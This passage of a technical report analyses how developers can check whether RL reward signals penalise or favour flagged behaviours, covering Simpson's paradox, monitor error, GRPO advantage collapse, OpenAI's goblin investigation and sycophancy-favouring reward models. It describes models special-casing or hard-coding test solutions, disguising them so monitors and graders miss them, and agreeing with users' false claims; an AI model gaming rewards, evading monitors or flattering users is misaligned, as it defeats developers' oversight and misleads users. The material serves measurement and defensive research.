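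The pooled figures are misleading because 80% of the flagged episodes come from hard tasks, where all episodes score badly, but only 10% of the clean ones do. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The pooled margin mainly measures the difference between hard and easy tasks, which doesn't affect the update because each group has its own baseline.

To get one figure, the developer should compute the margin for each task and then average the margins. The choice of weights affects the size of the result. Weighting by the number of episodes gives −0.13, and weighting by the number of flagged episodes gives −0.25. The weights a regression would use, n × p(1 − p), are 16 for the hard tasks and 18 for the easy ones, which gives −0.17. All three averages are negative because the hard and easy margins are both negative. If the two margins had opposite signs, the choice of weights could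 decide the sign of the average, so a report should also give the separate margins.

Pooling over training steps can cause the same error. Rewards usually rise as the model improves. If special-casing also becomes more common during the run, most flagged episodes will come from late steps, when rewards are high. The pooled comparison will then make special-casing look rewarded, even if flagged episodes received lower rewards than clean ones in every group.

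### How wrong flags shrink the margin

Flagging mislabels some episodes. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged episodes that actually show the behaviour, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of clean episodes that do not.

Let F be the mean reward of episodes that truly show the behaviour and C the mean of those that do not. If the mistakes are unrelated to the reward, then:

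1. The flagged group is a mixture, so its mean is PPV × F + (1 − PPV) × C.
2. The clean group is also a mixture, with mean NPV × C + (1 − NPV) × F.
3. Subtracting the first mean from the second gives

observed margin = true margin × (PPV + NPV − 1)

With a PPV of 0.70 and an NPV of 0.95, the factor is 0.65, so a true margin of 0.40 appears as 0.26. For example, if C is 0.80 and F is 0.40, the flagged mean is 0.52 and the clean mean is 0.78.

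Farahat writes the same factor as 1 minus the two shares of wrong labels and traces it to a 1973 result by the economist Dennis Aigner. As long as PPV and NPV sum to more than 1, random mistakes shrink the margin but don't change its sign. Dividing the observed margin by the factor recovers the true margin. The calculation should be done separately for each task or difficulty level, since the shares of wrong flags vary.

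They vary because they depend on how common the behaviour is. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, which deals with errors in reports of pesticide exposure, gives the standard equation:

PPV = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t))

Here p is the true rate of the behaviour, s is the share of episodes with the behaviour that the monitor flags (its sensitivity), and t is the share of episodes without it that the monitor does not flag (its specificity). When 30% of episodes show the behaviour, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a PPV of 0.89 and an NPV of 0.96, and a true margin of 0.40 appears as 0.34. When 2% of episodes show the behaviour, the PPV falls to 0.27, meaning most flags are false alarms, and the same margin appears as 0.11.

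So if a behaviour becomes more common during a run, the observed margin can triple even though neither the reward nor the monitor has changed. A developer who saw only the margins might think that the reward now penalised the behaviour more heavily.

### When the monitor and the reward make the same mistakes

The correction above assumes that wrong flags fall at random with respect to the reward. This is often false, because the skill that hides a behaviour from the monitor may also hide it from the grader. Consider 100 episodes on one task, scored by a language model that reads the code:

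| Episodes | Mean reward | Monitor's label |
|---|---|---|
| 60 honest solutions | 0.60 | Clean |
| 10 crude special cases | 0.20 | Flagged |
| 30 disguised special cases | 0.90 | Clean |

The 40 special-cased episodes average 0.725, so the true reward margin is 0.60 − 0.725 = −0.125, and the reward favours special-casing. The monitor catches only the crude cases. Its flagged mean is 0.20 and its clean mean is 0.70, so the observed margin is +0.50. The correction makes the estimate worse. PPV is 1 and NPV is 0.67, and dividing by the factor of 0.67 raises the estimated penalty to 0.75. A developer who checked the flagged episodes would not discover the error, because every flag is correct.

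Something similar happened in Farahat's data, though the error there did not reverse the sign of the estimate. A seven-billion-parameter language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. Measured against the employers' own records, it wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of non-remote jobs as remote in most groups of similar advertisements, and at most 2.3% in any group. But it missed 55% of remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. The missed advertisements were about twice as long and mentioned remote work in the middle or near the end, and long advertisements tended to be for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared, so the bias came mostly from which jobs the model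 missed.

Denteh and Kédagni (2022) show in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* that mislabelling can also reverse the sign of an estimate. They simulated studies that compare changes over time in a treated and an untreated group. The true effect was 3.0, and the cases with the largest effects got the wrong label. When the only errors were missed cases, the estimate was −0.4 at an overall error rate of 20% and −5.0 at 50%. When the only errors were false alarms, the estimate shrank but stayed positive.

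High accuracy does not rule out the problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues examined a toxicity classifier that was 92% accurate, but whose mistakes were related to whether commenters disclosed their race or ethnicity. Using its labels, they found a link between toxicity and likes that did not appear with human labels. Of the 48 studies they reviewed that used such classifiers, 85% reported measures such as precision, but only one reported using a method to correct for the errors.

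The risk is greatest when the flag is part of the reward. If the developers deduct points from every episode that a monitor flags, the episodes it misses get neither a flag nor a deduction. Comparing scores using that monitor's flags will then show a penalty almost automatically. The check needs flags from another source, preferably not the language model that did the grading. More automatic monitors may not help if they miss the same episodes. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) recommends collecting even a small sample of trustworthy labels when imperfect labellers may make the same errors.

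For a reward check, those labels should come from people who read a random sample of both flagged and clean episodes, from each level of difficulty, without seeing the rewards. Farahat used two readers and a written rule. The clean episodes take more work, because missed cases are scattered among many more episodes and each one read may represent hundreds. The developer then computes the margin on the sample, first with the readers' labels and then with the automatic flags, and adds the first minus the second to the margin from the full data. This correction remains valid when the flags' mistakes depend on the reward, because it compares actual rewards and doesn't use an error rate.

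However, a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting an automatic scorer's errors separately in two conditions reduced the difference between them from 0.113 to 0.032. With uncertainty about the error rates included, the plausible range for the difference was −0.146 to +0.197. The researchers prefer to check matched pairs directly where possible.

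### OpenAI's goblin investigation

*Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how OpenAI used a same-task comparison of this kind to find the cause of its models' goblin habit, mentioned earlier. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

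The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in all other responses. The instructions explained part of this, but mentions had become more frequent from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

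OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI calls this difference positive uplift, which corresponds to a negative reward margin.

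The habit was unusually easy to flag, since a word search finds every "goblin". Some uses are legitimate, but matching outputs by task deals with many of those, because a request for a story about goblins puts the word in nearly every output and leaves few clean ones to compare. Searching for related words needed more judgement. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further examples of the habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant. It also mattered to examine each reward signal separately, because a preference in one can disappear in the total.

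The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the creatures also appeared without those instructions. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, so it concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy condition to the other. It also described how the habit could reinforce itself. Developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, and the next model becomes more likely to produce the same words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins.

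OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

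The evidence is consistent, but OpenAI left out most of what readers need to judge the comparison. It did not publish the size of the uplift, any intervals around it, or the number of datasets and outputs. The 76.2% figure could mean 16 datasets out of 21 or 160 out of 210, and the second would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI also did not report what happened in the other 23.8% of datasets, how much the Nerdy signal contributed to the total reward, or whether the outputs it compared came from the same group and training step. It reports only one fall in goblin mentions, in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and attributes it to retiring the personality, so that fall does not show what removing the reward signal achieved.

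## Measuring the reward margin and judging whether it is large enough

After matching flagged and clean episodes, a developer can measure the gap between their scores in several ways, and the choice of measure can change whether the flagged episodes appear penalised or favoured.

### Four ways to express the margin

The mean margin per task is the natural starting point, because the update responds to differences in mean reward. A margin of 0.1 from a test suite is a tenth of full marks, but the same margin from a reward model is hard to interpret, because its scores have no fixed unit and no meaningful zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that preference data constrain only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged.

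Raters usually record which response is better but not by how much, so the size of a reward model's margin also depends partly on how the model generalises between comparisons, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to fit such data, a score difference of d means that raters prefer the higher-scoring response with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d). The best-fitting difference is about 2.9 if 95% of raters prefer the clean response, and about 0.4 if 60% do. A small margin may therefore mean that raters disagreed about the behaviour, not that they all considered it a minor fault.

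A second measure is the share of clean–flagged pairs on the same task in which the clean episode scores higher, counting ties as half. A share of 50% means neither kind of episode tends to score higher. Rescaling the scores does not change the share and outliers barely affect it, but it ignores the size of each difference. If clean episodes score 0.01 higher in 90% of pairs and 0.5 lower in the other 10%, the mean margin is 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.041, so flagged episodes earn more reward on average. Pass-or-fail tests will produce many ties, so the share of ties is worth reporting too.

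Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives the gap in average advantage, which is closer to what the update uses and can be compared between scorers. However, that standard deviation includes the behaviour's own effect on reward. If reward depends only on the flag, the ratio equals 1 / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of flagged episodes in the group. In a group of eight, the ratio is 3.0 with one flagged episode and 2.0 with four, whether the penalty is a thousandth of a point or a full point.

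The last measure is the margin for each reward component. The reward in Chen, Liu and colleagues' *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025), which trains models to combine written reasoning with running code, has three. A correct answer earns 1. Following the format earns 0.1, and breaking it costs 0.1. Taking more than six turns costs another 0.1. The researchers mention that code written by language models often degenerates into hard-coded scripts. Suppose a monitor flags those scripts, with these made-up results:

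| Component | Clean mean | Flagged mean | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.500 | 0.450 | +0.050 |
| Format | 0.060 | 0.090 | −0.030 |
| Number of turns | −0.040 | −0.005 | −0.035 |
| Total | 0.520 | 0.535 | −0.015 |

Hard-coding produces fewer correct answers, so the main component penalises it. But the scripts are short and tidy, which the two minor components reward, and together they outweigh that penalty. The component margins add up to the total margin only if the reward is a sum. In *SCOPE-RL*, for example, the labels on reasoning steps change the reward of correct episodes only, so they have no separate margin. In such cases, the developer can rescore the episodes with one component switched off.

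### When the average hides a rewarded variant

Suppose that flagged episodes score 0 or 1 equally often and clean episodes always score 0.7. The flagged mean is 0.5, so the margin is +0.2 and the reward penalises the behaviour on average. In a group of eight with equal numbers of each kind, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.37:

| Episodes | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 flagged, successful | 1 | +1.09 |
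| 4 clean | 0.7 | +0.27 |
| 2 flagged, failed | 0 | −1.63 |

The update encourages the successful flagged episodes four times as strongly as the clean ones.

The outcome depends on why they succeeded. If something in the text caused it, such as a better disguise for a special case, training can select for it. In a rough simulation, each update multiplies an episode's probability by e^(0.1 × reward), and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. The behaviour rate falls from 50% to 48% over the first nine updates because the failed variant disappears quickly, so a developer who looked only at the first ten updates would think the penalty was working. But the rate is back at 50% after 18 updates and reaches 91% after 100.

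If success is pure luck, like guessing a hidden value, nothing in the text distinguishes successful episodes from failed ones. Their updates then largely cancel, leaving the effect of the average reward. In the same simulation, the behaviour rate would fall to about 12% after 100 updates.

The pair share does not help here because clean episodes have the higher reward in exactly half the pairs. The developer should plot the rewards of flagged episodes instead of only averaging them, and report what share of those episodes had a positive advantage. Someone should also read the highest-scoring flagged episodes. If they share a feature, episodes with that feature need their own flag and margin, which would be −0.3 in this example.

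### How precise the margin is

With 200 matched groups and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the per-group difference, the standard error is 0.3 / √200 = 0.021 and the 95% interval is about ±0.04. A margin of +0.06 would then be clearly positive, but a margin of +0.03 would not. Halving the interval takes four times as many groups.

The calculation assumes that the 200 groups are independent, which is doubtful if the same tasks come round several times in a run. If the groups come from 40 tasks, each sampled five times, and the differences on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to about ±0.07. It is safer to resample whole tasks:

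1. Draw as many tasks as there are in the data, at random and with replacement.
2. Keep every group and every episode that belongs to each drawn task.
3. Compute the average margin, using the same weights as for the real data.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Resampling single episodes wrongly treats eight attempts at one task as eight independent pieces of evidence about the reward. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports a similar problem with results on pairs of models, where one model could appear in many pairs. Resampling models gave intervals two to three times wider than resampling pairs. The tasks should also be a random sample. The paper's original run used the first few prompts in each dataset, and in a sentiment dataset these were all positive reviews, which distorted the results.

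An interval that includes zero does not show that scoring is neutral. With 20 groups instead of 200, the interval would be about ±0.14, so an estimate of +0.03 would be compatible with a substantial penalty or bonus. To conclude that scoring is neutral, the developer should decide beforehand which margins are too small to matter and check that the whole interval lies within that range.

Margins for single tasks are much less certain. With three flagged and five clean episodes, and a standard deviation of 0.15 within each set, the margin's standard error is 0.11. Many tasks on a list of the most negative margins will therefore be there by chance. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found a similar problem in the labels that sort training prompts by difficulty. It compared the sets of prompts that two evaluations picked out, using 32 episodes per prompt. Sampling the same model twice produced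 about 81% as much disagreement as comparing models from separate training runs. A developer who divides tasks by difficulty before computing margins should expect some to land in the wrong class.

Even a correctly computed interval applies only to the training run it came from. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward bonus for giving consistent answers to different presentations of the same problem. The bonus raised consistency by 1.8 points with one random seed (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3) and by 0.2 points with another (−0.2 to 0.6). Each interval excluded the other run's estimate because the intervals accounted for noise in the evaluation but not for differences between training runs.

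### Whether another reward model would agree

Only the reward model used in a particular run is relevant to whether that run penalised a behaviour. Other reward models help determine whether the penalty would remain if the developers trained the reward model again.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models under identical conditions and used each to score the same responses on a scale from 1 to 20. For the accepted response in a typical pair, the scores had a standard deviation of about two points. Much of this came from some models scoring everything higher than others, which cancels out when one response's score is subtracted from another's within the same model. The variance of the difference between accepted and rejected responses averaged 2.37 on chat questions (a standard deviation of about 1.5 points)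 but only 0.09 on reasoning questions (about 0.3 points). A margin on a reasoning task is therefore likely to change less than one on a chat task if the reward model is retrained.

The mean and spread of such differences also provide information about the preference data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human preferences in different random orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the mean difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores across the ten models. This was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had been trained on those pairs.

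They then compared the human labels in a validation set with GPT-4's labels. The two agreed on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. Reversing the labels of the weakest training pairs improved the reward model. So if ten reward models consistently favour a behaviour that human raters seem to have rejected, one possible explanation is that the comparisons were mislabelled. However, GPT-4 is an imperfect judge and may share some of the reward models' preferences.

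Reward models that agree on preference data can disagree on the outputs that training produces. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the outputs. To check how stable a margin is, a developer should therefore rescore late episodes as well as early ones.

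*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) builds a set of reward models by giving each one a new random final layer and tossing a coin for every comparison, which then counts either twice or not at all. Each model learns from a different half of the data, but all of them start from the same pretrained model, so they may share its preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words related to agency and those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion, and traced the difference to the underlying language models. Including more than one model family would expose such biases.

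Agreement among the reward models would not expose errors that they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that did not answer the user but scored well with every reward model in their set. When all the models agree on the sign of a margin, the sign is more likely to stay the same after retraining, but they may all still reward the behaviour for the same bad reason.

### Regressing reward on features

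If a margin is surprising, a regression can help find which features of the text account for it. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, define a feature's imprint as its coefficient β in

reward = prompt term + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. The prompt term absorbs whatever the two responses to a prompt share, so β is the number of points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

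They applied this to 160,800 pairs of dialogues from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that a reward model might learn by accident. They scored the texts with two versions of an open reward model from OpenAssistant, one from before training on these preferences and one from after. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09, while the later model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but stayed positive.

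The earlier model was trained on preferences about summaries, web answers and instructions, and it gave harmful text higher rewards, other things being equal. This is a reason not to reuse a reward model for a behaviour its training data did not cover.

For a behaviour flag, the imprint is an adjusted reward margin with the sign reversed. The imprint can help explain the margin but can't replace it, as the length deduction example in the previous section showed.

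Revel and colleagues also measured alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. It fell from 43% before training to 26% after, although in 8% of pairs the model agreed with the human choice before training but not after. Apart from ties, alignment resistance equals 100% minus the pair share, if the pair share is calculated using human choices instead of flags. A developer should calculate it separately for the behaviour being checked, because a reward model that gets 74% of all pairs right might still get most pairs involving that behaviour wrong.

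Some of the resistance probably reflects poor labels. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those that the reward model ranked wrongly both times. Tone also affected the rankings. After another language model rewrote the style of a random 1% of the pairs, the share ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewrite made a chosen response less positive, the odds of a wrong ranking rose by 13%. These results depend on GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels, some of which changed when a different model assigned them.

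### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

A margin can have the right sign, a narrow interval and the support of every reward model in a set, and still be too small to change the model within the length of a run. The most direct theoretical treatment is by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They separate two properties of a reward model:

- Accuracy is the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward.
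- Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the outputs that the current model is likely to give to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled outputs.

A reward model can separate clean episodes from flagged ones with perfect accuracy and still have almost no reward variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and variance only on the distances between them. This happens, for example, if every clean episode gets the same score, 0.001 points above every flagged one.

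Their main theorem puts a lower bound on training time. To raise the average reward by a fixed amount, training needs a time of at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the increase, the penalty for drift, the length of outputs and properties of the network. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by ten. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks towards zero with the variance, because the update has almost no direction when outputs have nearly equal scores. A small initial gradient could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives shrink with the variance, which keeps the gradient small for some time.

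Two more theorems apply to a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each output. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly if that reward model scores one good output much higher than everything else. The best reward model for one language model can also be the worse choice for another, because the variance depends on which outputs the language model is likely to produce. A margin also depends on the outputs used to measure it, so it may be large on benchmark responses and tiny on the responses the model actually gives.

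Razin and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training examples came from the language model whose outputs would later be scored. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that kept every ranking but had smaller gaps between the scores. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each one.

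| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on none of them | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the uncompressed true reward did worse than training on one of the imperfect reward models. Initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one epoch, compared with −0.40 for accuracy. An average of the two had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation should not be taken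 as evidence that accuracy does harm. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

Three later papers are consistent with this result, though none changed the variance while keeping the rankings fixed, as Razin and colleagues did. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models pick the best of several finished responses, but that results in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce better models after training, and that a 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer outputs while a 72-billion-parameter one kept length stable. *p1* (2026), which trains a model to write better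 system prompts, comes closest to testing variance. On ten competition mathematics questions, the improvement in reward rose roughly linearly with the variance in reward between system prompts.

For a reward check, total variance is not quite the right quantity, because length, correctness and style all contribute to it. On a single task it splits into two parts:

reward variance = p(1 − p) × margin² + average variance within the flagged and clean sets

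The first part is the variance that the behaviour accounts for, which as a share of the total is p(1 − p) × (margin / standard deviation)². In the second section's group of eight, with three flagged episodes, a margin of −0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the share is 60%. With a behaviour rate of 5% and a margin of half a standard deviation, it is about 1%. The reward on that second task may still vary widely and teach the model a great deal, but almost nothing about the behaviour.

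### Groups without contrast

GRPO learns about a behaviour only from groups that contain both flagged and clean episodes. If all eight episodes in a group show the behaviour, deducting the same amount from each leaves the advantages unchanged. At a behaviour rate of 95%, about 66% of groups of eight contain no clean episode (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), so an equal penalty cancels out in those groups. At a rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups contain a flagged episode.

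| Behaviour rate | Groups of 8 with both kinds | Groups of 64 with both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | Nearly all |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly all |

Larger groups help less than the table suggests. For rewards of 0 or 1, Chen and colleagues show that the expected squared difference between a reward and its group's mean is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G), where p is the pass rate and G the group size. The same factor applies to a fixed penalty if p is the behaviour rate and the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. Raising G from 8 to 64 increases 1 − 1/G only from 0.88 to 0.98, because mixed groups become more common but the contrast within each is weaker. Larger groups mainly make the penalty signal more regular from one update to the next. With 16 groups of eight per update and a behaviour rate of 1%, more than a quarter of updates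 contain no flagged episode.

The table assumes that every task has the same behaviour rate. If the model instead special-cases every time on 5% of tasks and never on the rest, the overall rate is still 5%, but no group contains both flagged and unflagged episodes. The penalty then has no direct effect, however large it is. The developer cannot detect this from the reward margin, which can be computed only for mixed groups. A report should therefore give the share of flagged episodes that come from mixed groups. If that share is 10%, the margin does not cover the other 90% of flagged episodes, and the model did not learn directly from the penalty on them.

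With PPO the cancellation is not exact, because a new penalty on every episode produces negative advantages until the value function learns to predict it. These negative advantages still don't give the model an example of a clean episode to move towards.

### Advantage collapse

Even a mixed group contributes nothing if all its episodes receive the same reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often groups receive identical rewards when a program marks mathematics answers right or wrong. Its advantage collapse rate is the share of groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.000001. The rate averaged between 28% and 45% across six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on problems of intermediate difficulty in groups of eight. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 24.8% of groups were entirely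 wrong and 15.2% entirely correct.

Across 245 training set-ups that varied model size, problem difficulty and group size, the collapse rate over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. A collapse rate 20 percentage points higher was associated with final accuracy about 6 points lower. Model size and difficulty also affect accuracy independently of the collapse rate, so part of this relationship is probably not causal.

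Nearly all training steps can have zero advantage. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* used groups of four and yes-or-no answers in its logic experiments, and only 28 of 600 training steps had any nonzero advantage with one seed and 31 with another. A developer who spread the behaviour's expected decline over all 600 updates would have included about 570 in which the reward provided no gradient.

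To recover a signal, He and colleagues add invented reward values to a collapsed group when calculating its mean and standard deviation. If every episode is wrong, the invented values are above zero, so every real episode gets a negative advantage. If every episode is correct, they are below the real reward, so every real episode gets a positive advantage. This cut the collapse rate to 11–18% and raised average accuracy by 4 to 6 points. The paper does not discuss how the method affects reward checks when all eight episodes pass by special-casing the tests. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group, but the invented values would make it reinforce all eight episodes.

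### Trivial margins that become large advantages

When the rewards in a group are almost equal, dividing by their standard deviation can turn a tiny difference into a large advantage. Suppose that eight episodes all pass the tests, but seven get a reward of exactly 1 and one gets 0.999 because of a small deduction for length. The standard deviation is 0.00033, so the last episode's advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had failed the tests. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would only reduce the advantage to −2.03.

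A difference of a thousandth of a point can thus push a behaviour up or down as hard as a test failure. The danger is greatest on tasks that the model nearly always passes, where minor components decide the order. Averaging raw margins conceals it:

| Groups | Average margin | Standard deviation | Margin / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, with passes and failures | +0.10 | 0.40 | +0.25 |
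| Half, with passes only | −0.01 | 0.01 | −1.00 |
| Average | +0.045 | | −0.375 |

If flagged episodes are equally common in both halves, the reward penalises the behaviour by 0.045 points on average, but GRPO still makes the behaviour more common. The margin and the advantage gap always have the same sign within one group, but their averages over many groups can have opposite signs. When the algorithm divides by each group's standard deviation, the developer should divide each group's margin by the same number before averaging, and weight each group by p(1 − p).

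This division also makes Razin and colleagues' theorem harder to apply, because the theorem concerns an objective without it. They report that their conclusions hold for GRPO in practice. But by the advantage formula, shrinking all the rewards in a group by the same factor hardly changes the advantages, so low variance alone does not show that a margin will have little effect under GRPO. The share of the group's variance that the behaviour accounts for is more informative.

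Many training programs also scale down the whole gradient if its size exceeds a maximum. In the logic experiments the maximum was 1, and every nonzero gradient exceeded it, with sizes from 2 to 38. Multiplying every reward by ten would therefore not have changed the updates. A bonus or penalty could affect an update only by changing its direction, which means changing the advantages of some episodes relative to others.

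### A yardstick from the same run

No single threshold for a large enough margin works for every run, because step size and length vary between runs. But in most runs the reward clearly changed something, usually the pass rate, and the developer can use that for comparison.

Suppose half the episodes pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The standard deviation of the reward is then 0.5, so passing episodes score 2 standard deviations above failing ones. If the behaviour's margin is +0.05, that is 0.1 standard deviations, so the reward pushes against the behaviour one twentieth as hard as it pushes towards passing. By the formula that links margin and behaviour rate, if the odds of passing doubled in 20 updates, the odds of the behaviour would take about 400 to halve. In a run of 200 updates, a behaviour rate of 20% would fall only to about 15%.

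The estimate is rough because both margins change as the model learns and one may be easier to learn than the other. It can still distinguish a penalty that needed twice as many updates from one that needed a hundred times as many.

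## Reward models that favour sycophantic answers

Sycophancy is agreeing with a claim because the user holds it. A single episode shows that the model agreed, but not why. If a user suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model says yes, the model may be deferring to the user or may have the fact wrong. To find out, a developer can ask the same question without the suggestion and see whether the answer changes. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) uses matched prompts like these and counts a change from a correct or uncertain answer to the user's wrong one as the most direct evidence of sycophancy.

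Some apparent deference to users may be a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also move towards claims that the prompt attributes to other sources, especially sources that sound reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models followed the outside source more often.

A monitor should not flag agreement with a true claim, because a good reward favours it. Suppose that when the user is right, agreeing scores 0.9 and disagreeing 0.2, and when the user is wrong, agreeing scores 0.4 and correcting the user 0.7. The reward margin for sycophancy is then +0.3, which correctly favours correcting the user. A monitor that flags all agreement would also include questions where the user is right, which have a margin of −0.7. If there were four such questions for every one where the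 user is wrong, the average margin would be −0.5. A developer who responded by penalising every flagged answer would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

Recording agreement as a separate label on every episode is still worthwhile, because a habit of agreeing that is rewarded on true claims can spread to false ones, as hint-following did in the arithmetic experiment.

### Why raters reward agreement

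Reward models learn from raters, and raters have several reasons to choose an agreeable answer over a correct one. When they can't check the facts, they choose the more convincing answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give two more reasons: a rater may like an answer that sounds supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and prefer to see it confirmed. The second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira et al. conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than independent rating does, but they did not test it.

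*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

### The Claude 2 preference model

Much of the later work builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which begins by examining human choices in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, and a regression used these comparisons to predict which response the rater had chosen. Single features changed the chance of being chosen by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful responses, so the data encouraged sycophancy in some ways and discouraged it in others.

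They then tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction written by a person, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a helpful correction that explains why the user is wrong
- a sycophantic reply that argues convincingly for the misconception

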